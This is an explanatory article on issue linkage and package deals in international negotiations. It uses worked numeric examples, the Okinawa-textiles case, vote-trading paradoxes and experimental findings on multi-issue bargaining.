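# Issue linkage and package deals in international negotiations

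## What is issue linkage?

Issue linkage is the practice in international negotiation of a state agreeing to settle one issue only if another is also settled. A government may refuse to lower its tariffs until a neighbour signs a border treaty, or promise aid to a country that agrees to close a polluting power plant. States have tied trade to military alliances, and access to their markets to labour standards abroad. Economists and political scientists study linkage because it can produce agreements that talks on a single issue would not, and because powerful states can use it to obtain concessions that others would rather not make.

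In *The Politics of Linkage* (1980), Stein defines linkage as a state making its course of action on one issue contingent on another state's behaviour in a different issue area. For example, two governments negotiating over tariffs and visas link the issues when one of them will sign the visa text only if the tariff text is also adopted. If they are free to sign either text without the other, the issues are not linked, even if they discuss both at the same meeting.

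### The basic vocabulary

Upland and Lowland are two imaginary countries. Upland controls a dam on a river that flows into Lowland, and Lowland has the region's only seaport. Upland practises issue linkage when it agrees to release more water in summer only if Lowland opens the port to Upland's exporters.

A package deal is a set of provisions on several issues that the parties must accept or refuse as a whole. The two governments would make one by putting water, port access and rail fares into a single treaty that neither parliament could amend. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) describes a far larger package from the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization. Governments decided at the outset that members had to accept most of the resulting agreements together, so a country that wanted lower tariffs also had to accept rules on intellectual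 property and foreign investment.

A state accepts a deal only if the deal is at least as good as its no-deal value, which is what it expects to get if the negotiation fails. If Upland can ship its goods through a third country at a small extra cost, its no-deal value is high and it will give up little water for the port. Bargaining theorists call the no-deal value the disagreement point. It affects both whether the parties agree and how they divide the gains. In the two-player, two-issue model of *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points*, a player that improves its bargaining power over either issue does better in the joint settlement. A no-deal value is a forecast, so it can differ from the present situation. If Lowland expects a drought next year, it expects to be worse off without a deal than it is today.

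The zone of agreement is the set of deals that every party with the power to refuse prefers to no deal. Suppose Upland will release the water for any payment above 30 million dollars a year, and Lowland will pay up to 50 million. Every price in between lies in the zone. If Upland instead wants at least 60 million, the zone is empty and talks on water alone will fail, but adding a second issue may create a zone.

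A side payment is money or another transfer that a party receives in return for accepting a deal it would otherwise refuse. For instance, Lowland might pay a grant to the farmers in Upland who lose irrigation water. Cash could in principle settle many such disputes, but Conconi observes that governments rarely use it, which is one reason they offer each other concessions on other subjects instead. The boundary between a side payment and a linkage is blurred, since a concession on a second issue can serve the same purpose as a cash payment.

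Under a consensus rule, any participant can block a decision by objecting. If nineteen states favour a fisheries text and the twentieth objects, the text fails, but if the twentieth dislikes it and stays silent, the text passes. Consensus therefore differs slightly from unanimity, which requires every participant to vote yes. International organisations that decide by consensus usually avoid voting altogether.

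Conconi, following the economist Maggi, distinguishes three types of linkage by the stage of an agreement at which they occur. In negotiation linkage, governments bargain over several policies in a single negotiation. In participation linkage, they threaten sanctions in one field to bring other states into an agreement in another. In enforcement linkage, they punish a breach in one field with measures in another, for example by raising tariffs against a country that has broken a pollution treaty. Enforcement linkage doesn't require a package deal, because the tariff and the pollution limit may come from separate treaties signed decades apart.

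### Matters that affect each other, and matters that do not

Some issues are interdependent even before negotiators link them. Conconi considers two issues interdependent when the effects of a choice on one depend on the choice made on the other. For example, if two coastal states share a stock of cod, a quota of 10,000 tonnes is worth less when factories on the shore are poisoning the spawning grounds. Neither government can then judge an offer on fishing without knowing what the other will do about pollution. Countries can also link issues that have no effect on each other by trading concessions across them, provided the sides differ in how much they care about each issue.

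The standard example of issue linkage involves the return of Okinawa and Japanese textile exports. The United States had seized Okinawa from Japan during the Second World War and still governed it in the late 1960s, when the two governments were negotiating its return. President Nixon also wanted Japan to limit its textile exports, because he owed political favours to textile interests in the American South and feared that Congress would otherwise pass much broader protection. Japan's textile sales had no bearing on Okinawa's value to either side. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) uses tapes and telephone transcripts to show that Nixon decided to link the two issues around May 1969, after his National Security Council had concluded that seeking a unilateral Japanese concession on either was fruitless. The Japanese side resisted, fearing that any linkage would weaken its bargaining position,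 but eventually accepted the limits. In 1971 Nixon told aides, "I will make the link," and added that he favoured linkage whenever it served the overall interest.

Nixon's dealings elsewhere are the best evidence that the connection came from the bargaining rather than the subject. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to the same American industry, and the United States had similar leverage over them. Yet Musgrave recounts that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger refused to tie trade to security in those cases.

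Political scientists usually discuss this contrast in terms associated with Haas's *Why Collaborate?* (1980). Tactical linkage joins issues for leverage or some other bargaining advantage. Substantive linkage joins them because the parties have come to share an understanding of how the issues, or the goals behind them, are connected. The distinction is still used to classify linkages, for example in *The Role of Issues in Negotiation*, a later review of experiments and case studies.

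Haas's criterion depends on what negotiators know and want, so it differs slightly from physical interdependence. He argued that negotiators redefine the issues as their knowledge and objectives change. In the cod example, while the two governments' scientists disagree about whether factory waste harms the fish, a proposal to settle quotas and pollution together looks like a manoeuvre by whichever state has the cleaner coast. Once the scientists agree that the waste is harmful, the same proposal makes sense, although the waste's effect on the fish has not changed.

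Haas's later book *When Knowledge Is Power* (1991) adds a third category, fragmented linkage, between tactical and substantive linkage, and matches all three to the way international organisations develop. Organisations in decline can link issues only tactically. Those that adapt by adding new tasks to old ones rely mainly on tactical linkage and sometimes attempt fragmented linkage. Substantive linkage appears only where experts increasingly agree and politicians come to see their goals as connected. His example is the World Bank, whose task in 1945 was to rebuild Europe, by 1955 to spur industry in developing countries, and by 1975 to eliminate poverty. Haas counts this as learning rather than adaptation because a theory of development came to justify the older tasks as means to the newer ends. He notes that his scheme is a typology, not a tested theory.

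Negotiators can also use tactical linkage to hold their own coalition together. In the 1970s developing countries pressed for an Integrated Commodity Program, which covered many raw materials at once. Haas relied on an account by the political scientist Robert Rothstein, who thought the linkage was essentially tactical because it served only to keep the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries with very different exports, united. Governments eventually agreed on a common fund that differed from the proposal that had linked the issues.

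Observers can disagree about whether a linkage is tactical or substantive. The United Nations negotiations on the Law of the Sea covered seabed mining, fishing, rights of passage and pollution. Haas thought that packaging these issues was "premature", since they had little in common beyond their location on or under the water. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post, replies that they shared an underlying worry about coastal states extending their claims over the adjacent seas. On this view, a right to mine the seabed could become a pretext for naval patrols, so states that feared creeping territorial claims could not settle mining and passage separately. The post is an informal source and offers no documentary evidence, but its explanation is plausible and, if correct, would make much of the package more substantive than Haas thought.

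### When "no X without Y" is an offer, and when it is a threat

Stein's classification addresses whether linking two issues puts pressure on anyone, which is a separate question from whether the issues are connected. He uses games in which two states each choose between two actions. He excludes games with no stable outcome or two stable outcomes, because in those games each state's best choice already depends on the other's. In the remaining games, at least one state has an action that is best for it whatever the other does. Linkage makes that state's behaviour conditional when it would otherwise be fixed.

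Stein distinguishes three forms. Mutual linkage starts from an outcome that every party finds inferior to some available alternative. For example, one country may keep a high tariff and its neighbour strict visa rules. Each prefers to keep its own barrier whatever the other does, but both would prefer removing both barriers to keeping both. Each can then promise to remove its own if the other does the same. Threat-induced linkage is closer to what earlier writers had called blackmail. Stein argues that relations between the United States and its allies are a potential case of this form, whereas much of the literature treated alliances as a problem of paying for a collective good. The two cases differ in whether the allies are equal in power. Coerced linkage also involves pressure, but Stein separates it from the threat-induced form because it arises in a different set of games.

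A diplomat who says "no X without Y" may be offering an exchange or making a threat. The difference depends on the receiving state's baseline, which is how well off it would have been if nobody had proposed the link. The proposal is an offer if refusing it leaves the state at its baseline, and a threat if refusing it leaves the state worse off.

The European Union's tariff preferences for developing countries, as Conconi describes them, include both a threat and an offer. Under the ordinary scheme, exporters in eligible countries pay reduced tariffs, and the EU can withdraw the reduction if a country violates international conventions on forced labour. Under an additional scheme, vulnerable countries can gain further reductions by ratifying conventions on human rights, labour rights and the environment and accepting monitoring. Suppose the ordinary preferences save a country's exporters 100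 million euros a year and the additional ones would save them another 40 million. A government that declines the additional scheme keeps the 100 million, while one that persists with forced labour loses it. The EU could say "no preferences without labour rights" in both cases, but refusing leaves only the second government worse off than before.

The offer and the threat also impose different costs on the EU. The EU must deliver the extra tariff cuts when a country accepts the offer, but it has to carry out the threat only if the threat fails, and European importers then pay higher duties. Stein notes that whether a threatened act can be reversed affects whether others believe the threat. His example of an irreversible act is killing hostages, whereas the EU can restore a tariff preference later.

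This test is hard to apply because the baseline is often disputed. The EU grants preferences unilaterally and also removes them for reasons unrelated to labour rights. In 1998, for example, it ended them for Hong Kong, South Korea and Singapore because they had grown too prosperous to qualify. If the EU had already been about to remove a country's preferences, promising to keep them in return for better labour laws would be an offer.

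Okinawa is even harder to classify. Compared with continued American rule, the return of the island together with textile limits was probably an improvement for Japan's government, which had publicly pledged to end the occupation. Musgrave's formal model fits this view, since it assumes that failure leaves the status quo in place and that no party ends up worse off than before. But the United States had its own reasons to give the island back. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that it could well have lost its bases there altogether if it had refused to negotiate. If the island would probably have been returned without textile limits, Nixon's condition put that return at risk and was a threat. This second reading seems stronger, and it fits Musgrave's own description of a deal that Japan found unpalatable. In a related form of pressure, called hostage-taking, a state blocks something it could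 accept on its merits in order to extract a concession elsewhere.

### Two early views

Scholars in the 1970s mostly saw linkage as a form of pressure. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the highly publicised proposals looked like attempts by countries to extend their bargaining or veto power from one field into others. Kissinger had made this use of the word familiar by tying dealings with the Soviet Union to Soviet conduct elsewhere. Skinner (1994), in *Executive and Congressional Use of Security Linkage During the Late 1970s*, found that members of the US Congress tended to link particular issues tightly while the executive linked them more diffusely, and that both were responding to domestic politics as much as to Moscow.

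Tollison and Willett added a second rationale from the economic theory of exchange, arguing that states could use linkage to reach more agreements that benefited them all. They did not deny that the publicised cases were often exercises of power. Musgrave later objected that research in this tradition had focused too much on bargains between equals, and that the more important puzzle is how a strong state gets a weaker one to accept a lopsided deal. He also argued that both Haas and Tollison and Willett presumed that linked issues must be intrinsically connected. That criticism is hard to reconcile with Haas's category of tactical linkage, which needs no such connection.

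In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) combined the two views in one framework by treating the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding an issue can let one side use power to gain. It can also create, enlarge, shrink or even destroy a zone of agreement. Sebenius also warned that negotiators may not foresee how a new issue will interact with the old ones, and that each addition brings further costs and requires more information.

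## How can joining two issues create an agreement that neither allows alone?

Upland and Lowland, the imaginary countries with the dam and the seaport, can reach a deal on both issues even if talks on each issue alone would fail. Suppose a larger summer release of water (issue X) is worth 6 to Lowland (state A) and costs Upland (state B) 2. Opening the port to Upland's exporters (issue Y) is worth 5 to Upland and costs Lowland 3. Each number is the change from the country's no-deal value, in tens of millions of dollars a year.

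| | Lowland (A) | Upland (B) | Both countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water release (X) | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| Port access (Y) | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| Package of X and Y | +3 | +3 | +6 |

Upland vetoes a treaty on water alone because it would lose 2, and Lowland vetoes a treaty on the port alone because it would lose 3. If one treaty covers both issues, each country gains 3, so both sign. The water and the port are worth the same to each country as before, but each now receives something it values more than what it gives up.

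In general, the parties will agree to a package only if each party's gains and losses across all the issues add up to more than zero. In symbols, the condition is Σₖ v(i,k) > 0 for every i, where v(i,k) is the value of issue k to party i. A package can fail this condition even if the parties gain in total. If opening the port is worth −7 to Lowland instead of −3, the package leaves Lowland with 6 − 7 = −1 and Upland with +3. Lowland would refuse, even though the two countries together would gain 2.

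This failure depends on the port being all or nothing. Suppose Lowland can open half the berths, for half the cost and half the benefit. Lowland then gets 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, Upland gets −2 + 2.5 = 0.5, and both accept. Any share between 40 and about 86 percent would work. Sebenius pointed out that Stein's two-choice games leave out such adjustments, while Sebenius's own graphical method can handle them.

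### Why not pay cash?

The two countries could have used money to settle each of the original disputes separately. Lowland could pay Upland 4 for the water, which would leave each 2 better off. Upland could pay Lowland 4 for the use of the port, which would leave each 1 better off. The two payments cancel out, and each country ends up 3 better off, as under the package.

Tollison and Willett argued that linking two agreements can spread the gains more evenly when governments will not use side payments to do so. Most of the gains from one agreement may go to one side, and most of the gains from the second to the other. Tollison and Willett thought linkage would become harder, and so less attractive, as the number of parties and interests grew.

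Cash is more flexible than linkage, since a government can pay any amount, while there may be no second issue with the right imbalance of gains and losses. It is also less wasteful. Suppose opening the port costs Lowland 5.5. The package still passes, with a gain of 0.5 for Lowland and 3 for Upland, although the port measure costs Lowland more than it brings Upland. If Lowland simply paid for the water, the countries would gain 4 in total, compared with 3.5 from the package. Linkage can therefore lead countries to adopt a measure that would not be worth adopting if one could pay the other instead.

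Yet governments seldom pay. One exception, which trade experts criticised heavily, was an agreement under which the United States paid Brazil 147 million dollars a year so that the United States could keep subsidising its own cotton farmers. Part of the reason governments avoid such payments is probably political. A payment to a foreign government appears in the budget, where legislators can attack it, while the cost of opening a port is spread across local firms and is harder to see. Paying one neighbour may also encourage others to threaten harm in the hope of being bought off. And money sent to Upland's treasury may not reach the farmers who lose their irrigation water. *The importance of structure in linking games* (Just and Netanyahu, 2000) likewise treats countries as more willing to compensate each other in kind than in money.

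People may also dislike being paid off. In laboratory experiments in *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, one player could offer another money to avoid a costly contest. Theory predicted that responders would accept binding offers that strongly favoured the proposer. Binding offers reduced conflict, but responders rejected 30 percent of them, and proposers offered more equal terms than the theory predicted. Governments may be less sensitive to unfairness than individuals are, but they have to answer to voters, who may be just as sensitive to it as the players were.

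### When an extra issue helps one side or destroys the deal

The water and port package creates a zone of agreement, which is one of several effects Sebenius attributed to adding issues. Adding an issue can also eliminate a zone that already exists. Suppose Upland and Lowland have drafted a rail agreement that is worth 2 to each, and both would sign it. Lowland then refuses to sign unless Upland also gives up its claim to a small island in the river. The island is worth 1 to Lowland and 4 to Upland, so the enlarged package gives Lowland 2 + 1 = 3 and Upland 2 − 4 = −2. Upland refuses, and both countries lose the rail agreement. If Lowland drops this demand, the zone of agreement returns.

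If Upland loses only 1 by giving up the island, the package is worth 3 to Lowland and 1 to Upland. Upland signs because 1 is better than nothing, but it is worse off than under the rail agreement alone. Lowland has used its veto over the railway to obtain the island. This is Sebenius's one-sided gain, and it differs from the destroyed deal only in the size of Upland's loss on the island.

Lowland may not know how much Upland would lose by giving up the island. Suppose it believes the loss would be either 1 or 4, and that a refusal would end the talks. By demanding the island, Lowland would risk a certain gain of 2 for a possible gain of 3, so the demand is worth making only if Lowland thinks the chance of the smaller loss is above two-thirds. If Lowland could withdraw the demand after a refusal, it would risk less. But Upland would then have reason to refuse even when the island mattered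 little to it, hoping Lowland would back down.

Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, concludes from a model of policy coordination that linking issues cannot leave either of two states worse off. That makes sense if a state can refuse the link and still get the deal it would have had without it. The conclusion cannot hold for the rail agreement, where Lowland imposes the link by refusing to sign a text that both states prefer to no agreement.

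### Trading concessions

Linkage can also improve agreements that the parties could have reached separately. Suppose the two countries jointly own a new reservoir and a new dock and must divide the use of each. All of the reservoir's water is worth 3 to Lowland and 1 to Upland, and all of the dock's berths are worth 1 to Lowland and 3 to Upland. If separate teams negotiate the reservoir and the dock, and each team agrees to an equal split, each country gets 1.5 from one and 0.5 from the other, or 2 in total. If one team negotiates both, Lowland can take all the water and Upland all the berths, and each gets 3.

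The extra gain comes from the difference in priorities. If both countries valued the water at 3 and the berths at 1, their combined total would be 4 however they divided the two issues, and swapping concessions would only move value from one country to the other. Economists see the same logic in trade, where two countries gain by each giving up what it values relatively little. Negotiation researchers call this kind of exchange logrolling.

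Linkage is especially useful when an issue loses value if the parties split it. Urpelainen describes such issues as having increasing returns. One of his examples is an island, because half an island may be hard to defend or govern. In his illustration, half of a disputed asset is worth only a quarter of the whole to each state, so both would rather toss a coin for all of it. Two states with two such disputes can instead let each win one outright. Urpelainen notes that bargaining over a link itself takes effort, and studies alternatives such as international arbitration, whose one-sided rulings can serve the same purpose as the coin toss.

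The order of talks also matters. In the standard economic model of bargaining, patient parties take turns making offers until one side accepts. Suppose Upland and Lowland settle the reservoir first, put that agreement into effect, and only then discuss the dock. In the model, Lowland gets all the water and half the berths, worth 3.5, while Upland gets 1.5, less than the 2 it would have got from separate talks held at the same time. Upland gives way on water because the reservoir talks delay the berths it wants more. Once Lowland has its water, it can hold out for half the berths. A country therefore has reason to want its own priority settled first, and its partner has reason to insist on negotiating both issues together.

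### When one issue changes the value of the other

The arithmetic so far applies only if the two issues are independent. If they are not, the parties have to value the package as a whole. In the earlier case where opening the port costs Lowland 7, the package leaves it with −1. But if the extra river water also deepens the harbour, larger Upland ships can dock and pay Lowland fees worth 2. Those fees arise only if both measures go ahead. Lowland's total is then 6 − 7 + 2 = 1, so Lowland can accept the package.

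The interaction can also be harmful. In the original example, suppose the summer release makes the river too fast for the barges that carry Upland's exports to the port. This reduces the value of port access to Upland by 4. Upland's total falls from 3 to −1, so it rejects a package that looked attractive when its officials valued the two parts separately.

Interdependence also affects what happens if later talks fail. Conconi describes a model by the economist Copeland in which countries bargain over trade and a global pollutant. A country that exports pollution-intensive goods wants a binding free-trade agreement first. Free trade would lead it to pollute more if no environmental agreement followed, so its partners would have more to fear if the environmental talks failed. A country that imports those goods prefers to negotiate trade and pollution together, so the two may disagree about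 linking the issues even if both favour free trade and cleaner air.

### Who gets the larger share?

A package that both sides prefer to no deal can still divide the gains unequally. *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points* studies this division using axioms, which are properties that a reasonable settlement should have. Its model has two issues, each a prize of size 1, and each player has a no-deal payoff for each.

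One axiom requires the players to divide both prizes in the ratio of their no-deal payoffs when that ratio is the same on both issues. Another requires each player's total to stay the same if no-deal payoffs shift between issues without changing each player's sum, so that nobody gains by moving bargaining power from one issue to the other. Together the axioms imply that player i receives 2 × Dᵢ / (D₁ + D₂) in total, where Dᵢ is the sum of player i's no-deal payoffs over the two issues.

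Suppose Upland and Lowland each have a no-deal payoff of 0.1 on water and 0.1 on the port. Each receives half of both prizes, or 1 in total. Upland then finds a profitable use for the water it holds back, which raises its no-deal payoff on water to 0.3. Upland's total rises to 2 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 1.33, and Lowland's falls to about 0.67. In the paper's main solution, Upland's share of the port prize also rises, from 50 to about 63 percent, although nothing about the port has changed.

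The best-known alternative is the Nash bargaining solution, which here gives each player its no-deal payoff plus half of what remains. Applied to each prize separately, it would divide the port equally and give Upland a total of 1.1. Only the linked solution lets Upland's strength on water affect the division of the port.

The axioms describe a settlement that the paper presents as desirable, and it offers no statistical evidence that states bargain this way. It cites the 2003 to 2006 dispute over genetically modified organisms, in which the United States, Canada and Argentina prevailed over the European Union, as a case where trade power helped decide a matter that also involved the environment. One example chosen to fit the theory is weak support. The formula also depends on ratios between no-deal payoffs, so its results change if the analyst measures those payoffs from a different zero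 point. Because the two prizes always add up to 2, the model leaves out the gains from trading concessions. The model is more useful for showing how bargaining strength might carry over between issues than for predicting how much would carry over.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The two-state example assumes that the two sides' losses are similar in size. Just and Netanyahu examined this assumption using pairs of prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if both cooperated. They found that linking works when the two games favour different players by similar amounts. It adds little when the games are alike, because the players could already reach full cooperation by cooperating in each game separately, and the link only adds outcomes that heavily favour one player.

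Their motivating case was water negotiations between Israelis and Palestinians. They thought full cooperation on water projects would be efficient but would favour Israel, because of differences in the two economies and in the hydrology. Adding a second issue with gains that favoured the Palestinians could in principle make cooperation more acceptable, if those gains were large enough to offset the first imbalance without creating an equally serious one in the other direction.

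The example also assumes that each side knows what the other wants. Upland has reason to exaggerate how much it loses by releasing water, since a larger loss would justify a larger concession on the port. Linking a second issue gives both sides something else to exaggerate. Urpelainen describes how a state may misrepresent its resolve to get a better share, so its partner sometimes makes an offer that the state cannot accept.

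Negotiators can learn about each other's priorities by exchanging offers that cover several issues. If Upland offers a choice between more water with fewer berths and less water with more berths, Lowland's choice indicates which it values more, even if neither government trusts the other's statements. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, Yao, Brett and colleagues (2024) found that frequent multi-issue offers predicted higher joint gains even after they controlled for how much information the parties shared. In a separate study of senior managers, those with low trust made such offers more often than those with high trust. Knowing each other's priorities at the outset therefore helps but is probably not essential.

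Bargaining costs are harder to overcome. If preparing a joint negotiation costs Upland and Lowland more than 3 each, the package in the example isn't worth pursuing. Ministries that normally work apart have to agree on what they would give up for each other, and a delay on one issue holds up the rest. Conconi cites such costs to explain why linkage is not very frequent. The costs also rise with the number of governments, which may be why regional trade agreements link issues more often than worldwide ones.

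### What laboratory studies find

Laboratory studies can isolate how complexity hurts negotiations because the experimenter decides what each issue is worth. In *When less is more*, Arnold and O'Connor paired 312 undergraduates to negotiate a class trip and project. Some pairs had three issues to settle and others had seven. In the three-issue version, the number of businesses to visit was worth up to 800 points to one student and 100 to the other, and these values were reversed for the mix of businesses.

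Both versions offered the same total value. A student who won everything would score 1,300, and two students who split every issue evenly would score 650 each. If they instead traded concessions fully and split the remaining issues, each would score 1,000.

Students with three issues hoped for 920 points on average and got 789, while those with seven hoped for 806 and got 737. Trading fully would have earned them 350 points more than meeting halfway. Students with three issues captured about 40 percent of that gain, and those with seven about 25 percent. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the shortfall, since pairs had 30 minutes and used an average of 15 with three issues and 19 with seven.

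Arnold and O'Connor attribute the difference to lower ambitions and poorer judgement of the other side's priorities. Their figures better support the second explanation. Accounting for the students' goals reduced the estimated gap between the two groups only from 51 points to 44, while accounting for how accurately the students judged their partners' priorities reduced it to 26.

The four issues added in this experiment created no extra value, whereas governments usually add an issue because they expect it to create some. The study therefore measures the harm from complexity without the benefit that might justify it, as Arnold and O'Connor acknowledge. It also does not test whether linkage can create a zone of agreement, since almost any settlement gave both students some points, and only eight pairs failed to agree. *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake* (2024), an analysis of many studies,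 found no effect of the number of issues on how often negotiations ended in impasse.

Negotiators may reach poorer deals when they break up a long agenda and lose sight of trades between its parts. *How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations* (2021) reports four experiments with 815 participants, in which negotiators with more issues divided them into more small groups and reached poorer outcomes. For example, if Upland and Lowland settled water with fishing and the port with rail fares, they could miss the chance to trade water for port access. In Leuphana's *Negotiation Research* (2022), a university article about these experiments, the psychologist Marco Warsitzka recommends negotiating as many issues at once as the negotiators can keep track of.

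Adding issues also seems to weaken the advantage of making an ambitious first offer. ESMT Berlin (2025), a business school, reports that higher first offers led to better results for the person making them in 81 percent of the negotiations in its study, but that the effect weakened as the talks became more complex. A state that opens with an ambitious figure may therefore gain less from it in a package deal than in a dispute over a single price.

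Diplomats have advisers and months to prepare, so they may cope with seven issues better than students do. The students, though, could read their payoffs from a printed table, while governments have to estimate theirs and ministries often disagree. The size of the laboratory effects is therefore a poor guide to diplomacy, but diplomats probably also have trouble keeping track of possible trades.

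Agenda design can reduce that problem. In the experiments reported in *Structuring success*, negotiators with many issues did better when they grouped them into packages than when they discussed them all at once. The advantage appeared only if they kept every package open until the final agreement. Those who closed packages early could no longer adjust them when they found a useful trade with another package.

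## What changes when many states must accept one package?

When Upland and Lowland bargain alone, each can refuse a package that leaves it worse off. In a larger group, the decision rule determines who can refuse. Under majority rule, a majority can adopt a package over the objections of states it hurts. Under consensus, every participant can block a package, but they may still disagree about which of several acceptable packages to adopt.

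### Vote trading under majority rule

In vote trading, one voter backs another's position on a proposal in return for support on a different one. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended the practice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), because it lets voters give up influence over matters they care little about to gain it over those they care about a lot. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, agreed that each trade benefits the traders but showed that it can harm everyone else, and that if all the voters trade, they can all end up worse off.

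In their example, three voters decide six proposals by majority. The table gives what each voter gains or loses if a proposal passes. A proposal that fails is worth 0.

| Proposal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +2 | −4 |
| 2 | +3 | −4 | +2 |
| 3 | +2 | −4 | +3 |
| 4 | −4 | +2 | +3 |
| 5 | −4 | +3 | +2 |
| 6 | +2 | +3 | −4 |
| All six | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Each proposal has two supporters and one opponent, so if nobody trades votes, all six pass and each voter gets 2. B likes proposal 1 only mildly while C strongly opposes it, and their positions are reversed on proposal 2. If B votes against proposal 1 in exchange for C voting against proposal 2, both proposals fail and B and C each gain 2, but A, who liked both, loses 6. A and B can then make the same kind of deal on proposals 3 and 4, and A and C on proposals 5 and 6.

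| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After B and C trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After A and B trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After A and C trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each voter gains 4 from its own two trades and loses 6 from the trade between the other two. Refusing to trade would not have protected A, because B and C could defeat the first two proposals without its vote.

All three could agree to undo the trades. In *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé (2020) report a later proof that if voters can form groups of any size, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable result, one that no alternative would improve for everyone. That result can still be bad for A. In one such sequence, B and C follow their first trade with another on proposals 3 and 6, so only proposals 4 and 5 pass. B and C then get 5 each and A loses 8. The result is stable because any change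 would hurt B or C. Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading was probably beneficial and that systematic trading was the danger.

The four outcomes in the second table also form a cycle. A majority prefers the second row to the first, the third to the second and the fourth to the third, yet all three voters prefer the first row to the fourth. Miller's *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* shows that, under broad conditions, a majority can gain by logrolling only where such a cycle exists. This reverses Tullock's prediction that logrolling would end these cycles. Larger assemblies also allow trades that benefit only a minority, and those trades do not require a cycle.

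### What consensus does and does not prevent

Under consensus, all six proposals would fail if the voters took them one at a time, because each has an opponent who would lose 4. A package of all six would give each voter 2 and could pass. Deals between two voters would not produce this result. If A stopped blocking proposal 4 and B stopped blocking proposal 3, each would lose 2 overall, while C would gain 6 without conceding anything. The trades that would benefit the group do not benefit the traders, and the voter who stays out gains instead. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in an article also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found this problem under a unanimity rule. It is one reason to negotiate a single package with everyone taking part.

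Consensus also lets each participant refuse any package worth less than its no-deal value, but it doesn't protect states outside the talks. Suppose Upland currently exports through a third country, Midland, which earns transit fees worth 1 (again in tens of millions of dollars a year). Midland loses those fees when Lowland opens its port. The water and port package still gives Upland and Lowland 3 each, and they don't need Midland's consent.

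Participants can lose too, if a stronger state lowers their no-deal value. Suppose a package would leave a small state at −1, compared with 0 if there is no deal, so it plans to block. A large state then warns that it will cut off aid worth 2 if the package fails. Blocking would now leave the small state at −2, so it accepts −1. It still has its veto, but it ends up worse off than if the talks had never begun.

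Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) argues that similar pressure has shaped world trade negotiations. In his account, governments launched trade rounds by bargaining within the rules, where consensus produces roughly even gains, but closed them by bringing in power from outside the rules, which produces lopsided results and may leave some members worse off. Focus on the Global South's *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003), a campaign group's study based on interviews with developing-country delegates, alleges that strong members used intimidation, threats and bribery at the Doha ministerial conference. The allegations come from one side of the dispute, but they are consistent with Steinberg's argument. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) also observes that some members are less able than others to maintain a veto.

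### Choosing among acceptable packages

Suppose nobody applies pressure, and states A, B and C are considering three packages. Each state gets 0 if the talks fail.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Package 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Package 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Every state prefers each of the three packages to no deal, so the consensus rule gives no reason to choose one over another. The totals don't either, since each package's total is 9. Majority comparisons form a cycle, in which B and C prefer package 2 to package 1, A and C prefer package 3 to package 2, and A and B prefer package 1 to package 3.

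A chair who takes informal polls on two packages at a time can therefore influence the result by choosing the order. If the chair polls package 2 against package 3 and then the winner against package 1, package 1 wins if every state answers sincerely. But C may foresee that package 3 would lose the final poll to package 1, C's worst option. C then backs package 2 in the first poll, and package 2 wins both. The order still matters, but the chair has to anticipate such tactics.

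The drafter of a final text has a simpler method. If A writes the text and time is running out, it can propose package 1, and C will accept 1 rather than get 0. In the same position, B would propose package 2 and C would propose package 3.

This power depends on the other states believing that the text is final. Suppose C expects that blocking will lead to a new draft, and that each of the three packages is equally likely to pass eventually. Its no-deal value is then (5 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 3, so it blocks package 1. Likewise, A blocks package 2 and B blocks package 3. None of the three can pass, although a compromise worth 3 to each state still could. A firm deadline therefore helps the drafter, while a state that expects a poor draft has reason to delay.

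Steinberg finds that the European Community and the United States dominated agenda setting in the trade rounds. He also argues that the decision rules survived partly because they give powerful states information they use to set the agenda. If weaker members must voice objections to stop a text, drafters can presumably learn how much each will tolerate.

### Winning by adding an issue

A state that is losing on the existing issues can try to introduce another. Riker called this kind of strategy heresthetics. *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker 1984) distinguishes it from rhetoric, saying that rhetoric persuades people by argument, while heresthetics structures the situation so that they go along willingly. A new issue can work because a majority that agrees on one question is often divided on another. Suppose A and B have the votes to pass a fishing quota from which each would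 gain 1 and C would lose 3. C offers to lower its port fees if B drops the quota, which would give B 2 and leave C worse off by 1. B then gains 2 instead of 1 by siding with C, and C loses 1 instead of 3.

In a body that decides by consensus, C could block the quota. Adding an issue might still help, since a lone objector probably faces more pressure than one with allies.

Riker's main example is the convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787, where delegates argued all summer about how to choose the president. The original plan was election by the national legislature. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania and his allies wanted a president independent of the legislature but lacked the votes. In August John Rutledge of South Carolina, who favoured legislative election, moved that the two houses vote together. This would have let the large states, with more seats in the lower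 house, outweigh the small states, which had recently won equal representation in the Senate. The motion passed by seven states to four, but it turned a dispute about the presidency into one about the power of large and small states. Morris used this new dispute to revive an earlier alliance with the small states.

Riker argues that the motion created a cycle. Legislative election had beaten a system of electors in July, Rutledge's joint ballot beat the earlier form of legislative election in August, and electors then tied with the joint ballot. The evidence for a cycle is loose because one of the three links is a tie and the votes were a month apart, with some changes in attendance and in the wording of the proposals. It is also not a clean case of a loser winning by adding an issue, since Rutledge was on the winning side and his own motion gave his opponents an opportunity.

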